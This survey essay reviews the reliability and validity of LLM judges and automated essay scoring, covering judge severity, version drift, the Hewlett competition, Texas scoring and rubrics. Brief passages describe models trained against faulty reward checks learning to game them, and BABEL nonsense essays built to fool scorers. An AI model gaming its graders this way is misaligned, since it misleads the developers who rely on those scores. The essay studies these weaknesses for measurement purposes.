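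*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied generalizability theory to scores for 120 pieces of writing by learners of Chinese. It found that two trained human raters were more reliable overall than seven language models. Most of those models are now several generations old.

The proportions change when the result is an average over many works. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8 percent of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score to the choice of judge, and another 16.7 percent to judges' disagreement about particular responses. Prompt wording effects common to all judges accounted for under 0.5 percent, but those that differed between judges accounted for 12.4 percent, so a prompt tested on one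 judge may work differently on another. Adding more responses reduces the errors specific to each response, but not the error from the judge's severity. A confidence interval that leaves out the choice of judge therefore becomes more misleading as a benchmark grows.

All these reliabilities measure agreement with an average of similar judges, so a bias that the judges share counts as a real difference between works. Kishore demonstrates this by simulating scores on a six-point scale, with judges that favour long answers more than the humans do. The judges' average over four prompts and three models had a reliability of .93 and correlated at .88 with the human average. None of the agreement statistics revealed the bias, which appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with answer length.

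### When the figure describes the answers

Some popular reliability statistics can be calculated from one judge's verdicts under one prompt, without knowing which verdicts are correct. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why readers should be suspicious of such statistics. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known.

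The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. It was .522 for the judge's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones. A judge that never erred would have scored almost the same, so the .52 doesn't show that the judge was poor. The match was this close partly by luck, because the judge's mistakes clustered in a way that raised the figure. But with only one judge and one prompt, the data contain no variation between graders, so no calculation can isolate the judge's contribution. In simulations that fixed the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent of items, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

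The other two statistics treat the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger set and count the choice of items as error. That makes sense for an exam board that writes new questions each year, but it is irrelevant to whether the judge marked these ten items correctly. Even when every verdict was correct, one statistic gave .54 to .68 and the other .75 to .85, so neither should be read as the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, although both look like it.

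The judge's error rates are more useful. It credited answers with 10.4 percent of the items they had left out and rejected 0.1 percent of the items they contained, so a pass mark based on its scores would be too easy to reach. Measuring these error rates requires some verdicts known to be correct. A team without any can vary the judge or the wording of the prompt to see how much the scores depend on those choices, but this doesn't show whether the scores are right.

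### Putting severity on a common scale

Exam boards rarely have every grader mark every essay, so a pupil may be unlucky and get a harsh one. The many-facet Rasch model corrects for this by estimating the quality of the work and the severity of the grader together. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this form:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

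Here θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the grader's severity (not the reliability above), δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ_c is the difficulty of the step from score c to score c + 1. If the right-hand side is zero, the two scores are equally likely. For a grader one unit more severe, the odds against the higher score are e to 1, so that grader gives it 27 percent of the time when choosing between the two.

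The model assumes that a grader is equally severe towards every piece of work. When scores don't fit the model, researchers traditionally investigate the graders or the criteria. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the construct, rather than as a reason to adjust the model. In Sunkavalli's data, scores on different criteria were too strongly correlated for the model to fit well, so Sunkavalli checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages.

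Correcting for severity also leaves a good deal of disagreement. Cong and colleagues fitted the statistical model separately to ratings of the same news summaries by eight humans and 17 small open AI models. The human and AI estimates of a summary's quality correlated at .37, but the sizes of the ratings' deviations from the statistical model's predictions correlated at only .15. In a stricter comparison between three expert humans and the larger AI models, the rank correlation was .69 for quality and .09 for deviations. The AI models' ratings were most erratic on whether a summary was faithful to its source, while the humans' were most erratic on whether it was coherent, and subtracting a constant from a judge's scores cannot correct that kind of difference.

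### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any scores. The study covered 2,377 essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, and cost about $460. The judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama models, had to answer in at most 100 tokens, so none could reason in writing before giving a score.

On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B graded on average 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below it, a difference of 219 points. But all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores fell between .47 and .56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not know how harshly it graded.

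The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and Sunkavalli had only one per essay, so their reliability is unknown. That affects the zero point and the correlations, but not the 219-point difference between the judges. Two trained people scored the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. Comparing eleven judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people. Depending on the set of essays, the best judges' scores had a correlation of .51 to .69 with those of one trained rater, while the two trained raters' scores had a correlation of .62 to .77 with each other. On one set, the best judge's scores correlated more strongly with the first rater's than the second rater's did.

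Severity also seemed to depend on essay quality. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Much of this pattern could be a statistical artifact, since the essays with the highest human scores include many that the humans overrated by chance, and any second grader will tend to score those lower. To check, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, did not compress it on a third, and stretched it on the fourth.

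In all five comparisons, the newer version of a judge gave different scores from the older one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points harsher than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 19 points harsher than Opus 4.5. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' writing would appear to decline by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. All the models were run through one cloud service, so changes in the service may account for some of the shifts.

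Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result stable but not accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached a consistency of .80 with one call, and the other three reached it when two calls were averaged. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans, but the changes in rank were no larger than chance would produce. The test could only have detected large changes, so small ones remain possible. The second was "silent drift", in which a new version of a judge changes in severity but not in agreement with humans. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, changed in four of the five comparisons, so a team that tracked it would have had some warning.

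Halo is the part of the correlation between sub-scores that the works' real strengths do not explain. Whether the judges show more halo than trained humans is unsettled. The planned comparison found slightly more in the judges, but they had marked the Brazilian essays and the humans the English ones. When both marked the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The two people's halo figures also rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59 when Sunkavalli analysed them together with the judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared.

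### Anchors, monitors and separate calls

Sunkavalli then tested some remedies, outside the original plan. The simplest is to have people score a few anchor essays, measure the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs, and subtract it from all the judge's scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. Ten anchors reduced it to 167, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160. Also stretching or shrinking the scale reduced it to 154, but a more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the anchors.

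The correction helps more with pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong when judged against the human reference. The correction removes the judge's average harshness but not its disagreements with the reference about individual essays.

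To detect a version change, a team can score the same 20 essays with the old and new versions and compare the averages. This method caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift in Claude Opus took about 100 essays. The team has to collect the old version's scores while that version is still available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider of one of the 12 judges withdrew it.

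Asking for each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo figure from .31 to .16 among the cheaper judges, with five of the six improving. It also multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria. The extra expense is worthwhile if a pupil will act on the separate scores, but hardly worthwhile if only the total counts.

### Which errors harm which use

The same error can be harmless in one use and ruinous in another.

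| Error | Training on scores compared within a group | Pass mark | Comparing two models' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant severity | Cancels | Moves everyone towards passing or failing | Cancels if one judge scores both |
| Change of judge version | Cancels if it falls between groups | Moves the standard without notice | Creates a false difference if it falls between the two models |
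| Random noise | Slows learning | Misplaces works near the mark | Shrinks as the number of works grows |
| Consistent preference, such as for length | Builds up over training | Favours works with the preferred feature | Favours the model that has more of it, however many works there are |

A judge's severity cancels out in training only if the same judge scores the whole group. If a developer saves time by dividing a group of memos among several judges, each memo's advantage depends partly on which judge scored it. If the judges differ as much as the two at the extremes of Sunkavalli's study, the choice of judge could easily affect the advantage more than the memo's quality does.

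Noise causes the most trouble when the answers are equally good. Suppose four memos deserve the same score. Any differences between their scores are then errors, and the best update would be none. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so unless they tie exactly, the squared advantages add up to four, the number of memos, and the errors alone produce a full-size update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum squared error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards in the group, so this minimum quadruples when the variance falls to a quarter.

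Leaving out the division helps when scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a model on open-ended requests with a learned reward. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate from 57.0 to 61.2 percent on a general benchmark, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on creative writing. On mathematics, where the reward was an exact check of the answer, the division made little difference. The open-ended win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments.

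Averaging a panel's verdicts may not protect against the problem. Li and colleagues describe a group in which one person out of 40 named a film on one recommended list, and nobody named any film in the same position on the other lists. After the division, that film counts as much as one that all 40 people had named.

The model in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* assumes that errors are random and independent. It also gives the chance that noise reverses the direction of an update. If the noise is as large as the real differences in a group of eight answers, an answer one standard deviation better than average gets a negative advantage about 14 percent of the time. For an answer half a standard deviation better, the chance is about 30 percent.

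Over a long training run, random grading errors push the policy in different directions and largely cancel, while a judge's preference for long memos pushes it the same way every time. Suppose the typical random push is ten times as large as the push from the preference. If the pushes simply add up, the random total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the preference's total grows in proportion to the number of updates. The two totals are equal after 100 updates, and after 10,000 the preference's total is ten times larger.

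Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checks. If a check randomly accepts a share a of bad answers and rejects a share b of good ones, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b, so it weakens but keeps its direction as long as that factor is positive. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, discussed in the review, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. A different model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, which the formula does not predict. A weaker signal also slows learning, and a developer's budget may run out before the model catches up.

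*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by training models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checks. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a check that rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the check accepted any answer containing a certain word, the models learned to write in the style associated with that word. With "Certainly", their accuracy stopped improving too early, and with "python", it fell almost to zero. The check's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

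## Validity and the record of machine essay scoring

In 1966 Ellis Page reported that a computer program's grades for student essays were indistinguishable from those of human readers. The program could not read, so it used measurable approximations of the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, such as fluency or diction. Page later called the approximations proxes and the qualities trins. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes how developers built the systems that followed. They took a few hundred essays on one topic, had as many people as possible grade them, chose the proxes that best predicted the grades, and combined those into a formula.

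A typical formula is a regression:

predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ.

The x's are the proxes, and the computer chooses the weights b that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and human grades. The reason a prox predicts the grade doesn't affect its weight. If better writers use more semicolons, semicolons will get a positive weight, even if no reader ever gave a mark for one.

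Testing specialists use the word "construct" for the ability a test is supposed to measure. A score can lack validity because it ignores part of the construct, such as whether an argument holds together, or because it responds to something outside the construct, such as how fast a student types. Comparing a machine's scores with human readers' scores will not reveal either fault if the features the machine measures rise and fall with the qualities the readers value.

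Early reports relied heavily on agreement with human readers. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops e-rater, tried a prototype on essays from the GMAT, a business-school admission test. Burstein, Braden-Harder and colleagues (1998) reported in *Computer Analysis of Essay Content for Automated Score Prediction* that the prototype scored within one point of the human readers on 95 percent of 275 essays. This measure is generous because, on a six-point scale, a program that gave every essay a 4 would agree with any reader who gave a 3, a 4 or a 5.

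### What a word count can do

Attali and Burstein concede that a program that scores essays only by length can agree with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other, but they add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

A program that only counts words can agree with each of two human readers slightly better than they agree with each other, because its count has no random error. Suppose the two readers' grades correlate at .60. Each reader's grades then correlate with the true score at √.60, or .77. If word count correlates with the true score at .80, the program will correlate with each reader at .80 × .77, or .62.

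Length predicts grades much better on some writing tests than on others, so a proxy that works on one task may be worthless on another. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, combined results from several tests and found that length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write. With an hour it accounted for about 20 percent, and with 72 hours for 10 percent or less. In an untimed psychology assignment with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7 percent. Perelman concludes that the link is largely a product of short tests on subjects students have not thought about. Some of the drop may also come from word limits, because length can't predict much when all the essays are about equally long.

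The 2006 version of e-rater was an attempt to do better. The first version had used more than 60 features. The new one used about ten, each of which was supposed to correspond to something a writing teacher would recognise. Four of them measure errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style, in the form

log [(number of errors + 1) / number of words].

Attali and Burstein added the 1 because many essays contain no errors of a given kind. They note that this gives a flawless short essay a worse figure than a flawless long one. The fraction is 1/150 for a 150-word essay and 1/450 for a 450-word essay.

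Two more features, organization and development, come from a program that labels parts of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. Organization measures how close the essay comes to a five-paragraph model with three supported main points. Further main points don't raise this measure. Development is the average length of the parts in words. The remaining features measure the level of the vocabulary and how similar it is to that of essays that people have already graded.

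Attali and Burstein tried to make these measures relatively independent of length, but Perelman doubts they succeeded. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the word count, and Perelman cites a later ETS study which found that word count could replace both features. He also objects that the vocabulary features reward long and rare words, while most guides to English style recommend short and familiar ones.

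Attali and Burstein compared e-rater's scores with human scores on essays that the same students wrote on different topics. They found that e-rater's scores were more consistent from one essay to the next than human scores, and that the two kinds of score correlated almost perfectly after correction for unreliability. This is a better test than agreement on single essays, because a reader's passing mood can't affect it. But a student who types quickly will write long essays on both topics, so scoring by word count alone could also do well on this test.

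Comparisons with evidence from outside the test gave mixed results. In one study Attali and Burstein cite, a rival system's scores correlated with teachers' judgments and a multiple-choice writing test about as well as human essay scores did. In another, e-rater's scores correlated somewhat less well than human scores with outside evidence of writing ability. If a machine matches human readers on the essays but correlates less well with outside evidence, it has probably missed something the readers noticed.

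### Rules for accepting a machine

Testing companies commonly decide whether a scoring machine is good enough by rules from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, gives three of them:

1. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between machine and human scores should be at least .70.
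2. That QWK should be no more than .10 below the QWK between two human raters. This is the limit on degradation.
3. The machine's average score should be within .15 standard deviations of the human average.

Texas applies its limits to groups of students, such as girls or students still learning English, as well as to everyone together.

The .70 threshold comes from the idea that scores correlating at .70 share about half their variance (.70² = .49). Both of the first two rules are needed. If two people agree at only .50, a machine at .40 passes the second rule, though hardly anyone would want to use it. Human raters can also fall short of a fixed threshold. In the Texas data, two human raters had a QWK of .67 when they scored fourth-graders' spelling and grammar.

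These rules all compare machine scores with human scores. If essay length accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human scores, it correlates with them at .63 to .77. A developer could rescale word counts to have the same average and spread as the human scores, and the QWK would then be about as high as the correlation. On some 25-minute tests, a program that only counted words could satisfy all three rules.

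### The Hewlett competition

In 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition between nine companies' essay-scoring engines. The organizers used 22,029 pieces of student writing from six American states, in eight sets, and held back 4,343 for testing. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human ones. The University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy", and newspapers repeated the claim.

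In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, first published in 2013, Perelman (2024) argued that the data did not support this. The study had measured human reliability by comparing two readers with each other, but it had measured the engines against a "resolved score" derived from both readers. In four of the eight sets, which contained more than half of the writing, the resolved score was the higher of the two readers' scores.

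Perelman compares this to two people applying for a job as an essay reader. The company judges one applicant by agreement with an existing reader and the other by agreement with the higher of two readers' scores. It tells the second applicant this in advance, so that applicant rounds up when in doubt. The averages in the four sets fit this account. The human readers averaged .12 to .18 points below the resolved scores. The engines, whose developers had fitted them to resolved scores, averaged between .17 points below and .08 above.

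Three other sets used roughly the sum of the two readers' scores. That too is an easier target than a single reader's score, as it was for the AI judges of emotional-support replies. If two readers' scores correlate at ρ, an equally good third reader's scores will correlate with their sum at ρ√2 / √(1 + ρ).

| Essay set | Correlation between the two readers | Expected for a third reader against their sum | Median engine against the resolved score |
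|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | .78 | .80 |
| 7 | .72 | .78 | .78 |
| 8 | .61 | .68 | .70 |

So the engines' apparent lead over people nearly disappears on these sets, but they still come out level with a human reader.

One set allows a direct comparison between the second reader and the engines, because its resolved score was the first reader's score alone. The set was an argumentative essay scored separately for ideas and conventions. The second reader's QWK was .80 for ideas and .76 for conventions, and no engine exceeded .74 on either.

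Some of Perelman's comparisons are unfair to the engines. On set 1, the readers gave identical scores 64 percent of the time, while the best engine matched the resolved score only 47 percent of the time. But the readers used a six-point scale and the resolved scores ran from 2 to 12, which made exact matches harder for the engine. Failures against the .70 rule are more informative. Of the engines' 81 QWK values, 28 fell below .70, compared with one of nine for the human readers.

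Perelman's other main complaint is that much of the competition had little to do with writing. In five of the sets, the average response was between 99 and 173 words, about a paragraph. Four sets tested reading, and the graders marked them for content alone. In one of these, students had to describe the obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed the obstacles. Perelman suggests that a simple program could do well by looking for key phrases. That is a fairly reasonable way to mark the airship question, since naming the obstacles is most of the task, but success at it is little evidence that a machine can judge an argument. The organisers had also removed all the paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them even in scoring the longer essays.

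Perelman called on Shermis and Hamner to retract the study or answer the criticisms, and to publish the test data. According to Inside Higher Ed, Shermis replied that some of the data were already online and that developers had used them in a public contest to improve scoring software. His reply addresses part of the request for data but not the objection about two different standards. Perelman also cites a press interview in which Shermis said that major vendors had required, as a condition of the study, that he run no statistical tests on the results.

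### Essays written to fool the machine

Agreement figures come from students who were trying to write well. A playful or hostile student might instead write an essay in bad faith without the machine being able to detect it, which Page and a co-author, Petersen, called the "defensive" objection to machine scoring.

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues described how ETS tested its own essay scorer, e-rater, by inviting people to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. The contributors included writing specialists, linguists, and experts in language testing and software, according to a summary from the NCTE, the American association of English teachers. Human readers also scored the essays. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater could misjudge essays if it were the only grader in a high-stakes exam.

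Repetition was one of e-rater's weaknesses, perhaps because pasting in a sound paragraph several times makes an essay longer without raising its rate of errors or taking its vocabulary off the topic. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in *Stumping e-rater* that ETS responded by adding flags to later versions. Essays with this kind of repetition now go to human raters without an e-rater score. On the GMAT, e-rater was in any case only a second rater alongside a person.

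A flag addresses the specific trick it was designed to detect. Perelman later helped create BABEL, a program that takes a few words from an essay question and produces 500 words of pretentious nonsense, to show that scoring engines would accept it. ETS researchers then developed software that could recognise BABEL's essays. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center complains that they set out to catch the critics instead of fixing the scoring, and points out that an expert reader would catch the nonsense too. Perelman then tested e-rater with longer BABEL essays, made by shuffling together two short ones on the same topic.

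BABEL is better evidence about validity than another agreement study would be, though it is not much of a practical threat because no student can run it in an exam hall. If one essay in a thousand is nonsense, a machine could give all such essays top marks and its QWK would barely change. BABEL's essays also have long words and sound grammar but no meaning, which separates features that normally go together. If a machine scores them highly, it must be responding to the words and the grammar. Ordinary students seldom write anything like this, but training a language model to raise a judge's scores amounts to an automatic search for such essays.

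### Dividing the work in Texas

In spring 2024 Texas used software and people to score 9,690,388 written responses from its reading and writing tests. The tests had 16 short questions and eight essays, for pupils from third grade to high school. An engine built by Cambium Assessment scored every response. The state then sent some responses to human raters, who did not see the engine's score, and the human score became final for those responses.

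| How the response got its final score | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |
| Human, after a random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Human, because the response looked unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Human, because the engine's confidence was low | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

(The Texas Education Agency's report also gives 72.2 percent for the engine's share, but that can't be right if people scored 28.2 percent.)

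Random checks by human raters show how well the engine scores typical work, and they supply new human scores. Cambium used the first of these scores to refit the engine to that year's responses, then rescored everything. Humans also check responses flagged for having many words new to the engine or for suspicious scores, such as a high score for a very short essay. Expert raters gave a zero to between 97 and 100 percent of the responses flagged for unfamiliar words, so that flag was a good detector of gibberish.

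The third route uses a separate statistical model to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. A response goes to a person if its predicted chance of a match is in the lowest tenth. The share in the table is above a tenth because the state applied this rule twice, before and after the refit. "Confidence" here means expected agreement with people, so it will be high even where the engine has learned a mistake that people consistently make.

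On the random sample, the engine's QWK with the final human essay scores was .81 to .92, well above the .70 rule. This comparison has the same weakness as the Hewlett study's, because the human score was usually the sum of two raters' scores. The state also compared single scores, and on these the engine agreed with the human raters as well as another trained rater would. One part of the engine imitates the first rater and another part imitates the second. The QWK between the first part and the first rater was within about .04 of the QWK between the two raters, and the second part agreed with the second rater slightly better than the first rater did.

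On the low-confidence essays, the engine's QWK with human raters fell to between .38 and .76. Agreement between the human raters fell by .27 on average, almost as much as the engine's drop of about .30. Part of the fall reflects the narrower range of quality among these essays, but exact-match rates fell too, so people evidently also found them hard to score. Sending a difficult essay to two raters, with an expert to settle any large gap, is surely better than relying on the engine, though the more careful opinion this produces can still be wrong.

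Another group of responses got an automatic zero that no person reviewed. These were blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", text mostly in Spanish, the same text copied over and over, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays with at least 80 percent of their text copied from the test. They made up about a tenth of all essays, or some 320,000. In third grade, 9.6 percent of essays were too short and 5.4 percent were mostly copied. Most of these zeros were probably deserved, but the random checks excluded these essays and so can't show how many zeros were undeserved.

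The results for student groups are reassuring but limited. The state compared engine and human scores for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, economically disadvantaged students, and English learners. The engine passed on all eight essays for every group. It narrowly failed on one of the eight two-point questions for boys and for English learners, matching the final human score 78 to 79 percent of the time, while two people matched each other about 84 percent of the time. The largest gap in average essay scores was in third-grade spelling and grammar, where the engine scored white students .15 standard deviations lower than people did.

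These comparisons leave out the automatic zeros and treat the human scores as correct. If raters mark down a dialect that has nothing to do with the quality of the writing, an engine fitted to their scores will do the same, and its scores for students who speak that dialect will be close to the human scores. To detect this unfairness, the state would need evidence from outside the scoring, such as how the students write in later courses.

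### Language models and physics essays

Language models can follow an argument far better than e-rater could, so the objection that the machine merely counts words is much weaker now. But researchers still validate these models mainly by comparing their scores with human ones. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) did this for physics in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. At Durham University, they had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark exam questions, essays and scientific plots that people had already marked.

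A marker can reproduce the distribution of marks without any ability to tell good work from bad. Suppose five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, and a marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and the spread are correct, but the best essay has the lowest mark and the rank correlation is −1.

On structured questions, the models could distinguish better answers from worse ones. When they graded without the official solutions, their rank correlations with human marks were .61 to .69 on 771 university exam questions and .72 to .85 on 1,151 school and textbook questions. With the solutions, the correlations on the school and textbook questions rose to .82 to .89. Earlier language models had written all the answers, so the correlations might be lower for real students' work.

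When the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong solution, the five models' average mark was off by 32 percent of the available marks, compared with 13 percent when they had no solution. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks, because it did not match the false solution. The rank correlations fell only to between .59 and .74, so checking the ranking alone would have missed most of the error.

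Even correct solutions reduced only one kind of error. Without solutions, every model gave full marks on 13 questions where the human reference mark was zero, typically because the answer looked plausible but had the wrong number. With solutions, this happened on only two questions. But the number of questions where every model gave zero to an answer with full human marks rose from nine to 12. Some of those questions asked for a rough estimate, such as how many books a library could hold. Many answers to such questions are acceptable, so a single solution is a poor test.

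The three models that could process images also agreed closely with human markers on 1,400 scientific plots from a laboratory course, with rank correlations of .84 to .91. The markers had no detailed marking scheme, but a good plot has sensible axes, labels, units and scales, and anyone can see whether a plot has them.

The essays covered topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Each script contained five essays of around 300 words, and five experienced markers gave it a mark out of 100. Yeadon and colleagues then had the models mark 55 scripts in three ways: with no guidance, with the guidance the human markers had used, and with that guidance plus five sample scripts and their marks.

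| | Average mark | Spread (standard deviation) | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | .09 |
| Models, with guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | −.04 |
| Models, with guidance and samples | 64.0 | 4.3 | .03 |

The correlations are for the average of the five models' marks. The samples brought the models' average close to the human one but did not improve their ranking of the scripts. They also reduced the typical gap between the models' average mark for a script and the human average from 13.4 marks to 3.2. A program that gave every script a 66 would typically have been off by only about 2.3 marks, because the human average, taken over five markers, varied so little from script to script. The 3.2-mark gap therefore does not show that the models outperformed the experts, even though two human markers typically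 differed by 6.8 marks.

The models' poor ranking may partly reflect the unreliability of the human marks. The markers' rank correlation with each other averaged .054, and the reliability of a single marker was .035, with a confidence interval from −.01 to .11. Both figures are far below the .31 for Diederich's untrained readers. One reason may be that the Durham scripts were closer in quality, since most marks fell within a few points of each other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five such markers gives a reliability of only .15, so even a perfect judge could expect a correlation with the average of no more than √.15, or .39.

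With 55 scripts, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±.26. A good judge whose marks correlated at .60 with the true scores would have an expected correlation of only .23 with the human marks here, which is too low to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample this small. Yeadon and colleagues therefore warn against reading the result as proof that language models are bad at marking essays. In Sunkavalli's audit, where trained raters agreed with each other much better, the best models' correlations with them were .51 or higher. A newer model would not have helped at Durham, because the human markers agreed with each other too little for any model to correlate strongly with their marks.

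The Durham results are also relevant to the Texas approach of sending doubtful cases to people. Yeadon and colleagues asked whether the five models were least accurate on the work they disagreed about most. On the school and textbook questions they were, with a correlation of .85 between disagreement and error. Having a person mark the 20 percent of answers with the most disagreement would cover 59 percent of the total error and halve the average error on the rest. The correlation was .40 on the exam questions, .13 on the plots, and −.28 on the essays.

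When a question has one right answer and two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. With essays, two different marks may both be defensible, and all five models may agree on a mark that only reflects where marks usually fall. A university that wanted people to catch the models' mistakes on those essays would do no better by choosing essays where the models disagree than by choosing at random. It would first need human markers who could agree on which essays were better.

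## Rubrics and the limits of written criteria

The Durham markers had written guidance and still could not agree on which physics essays were better. One response is to give graders more written guidance, such as a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. Graders can score in several ways, with or without a rubric.

In holistic scoring, a grader reads the whole piece and gives it a single score, perhaps using a description of typical work at each level. In analytic scoring, the grader scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the scores. In primary-trait scoring, the grader judges only how well the piece achieves the task's main purpose, such as persuading a particular reader. AI developers often go further than analytic scoring and reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*,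 call such rubrics atomic.

Suppose a nurse has to persuade a ward manager to move a colleague from the day shift to the night shift, and writes:

> Nights have one nurse for eleven patients and days have one for five. All three of last months falls happened after midnight. Moving one nurse from days to nights costs nothing. Day staff will object, so lets try it for four weeks and count the falls.

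Two apostrophes are missing, and the claim about cost is wrong, because this hospital pays more for night work. A reasonable grader might score the message like this:

| Method | What the grader scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | The whole message, from 1 to 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Analytic | Ideas 5, organisation 5, accuracy 2, mechanics 2, each out of 6 | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Primary trait | Gives the manager a reason to act and answers the likely objection, from 0 to 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) |
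| Atomic | States both ratios (yes), cites the staffing rule (no), addresses cost (yes), gives a start date (no), says how to judge the trial (yes) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

With a pass mark of 70 percent, the message passes under holistic and primary-trait scoring but fails under analytic and atomic scoring. This can happen without the grader changing their mind about anything. Primary-trait scoring ignores the apostrophes, while this analytic scheme gives mechanics a quarter of the marks. The atomic rubric gives credit for addressing cost even though the message's claim about it is false.

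### What education research found

Rubrics seem to help graders agree. In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic and topic-specific and graders also get training or sample answers. But they found that a rubric does not make scores valid by itself. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, also found that rubrics can lead graders to a fairly common interpretation of student work, and asked researchers to pay more attention to validity. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, wrote that the evidence for rubrics had been growing steadily and so had the criticism.

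Agreement is easier to improve than validity, as Kahn's teachers and their five-paragraph essays showed. The choice of rubric also depends on who will use the score. According to a guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), which draws partly on Jonsson and Svingby's review, analytic rubrics are often more accurate for individual students, while holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for large-scale tests.

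### Sadler's objection

A better list of criteria might not fix the problem. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that the fault is in the method. He says that even if graders never made a mistake, holistic and analytic grading would produce different grades for many of the same works, because analytic grading misses things that a well-managed holistic judgment can catch. His argument covers tasks with no single best answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

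1. Quality is judged as a whole. An experienced grader forms an overall impression and then uses criteria to explain it. Two works can differ in almost every particular and be equally good.
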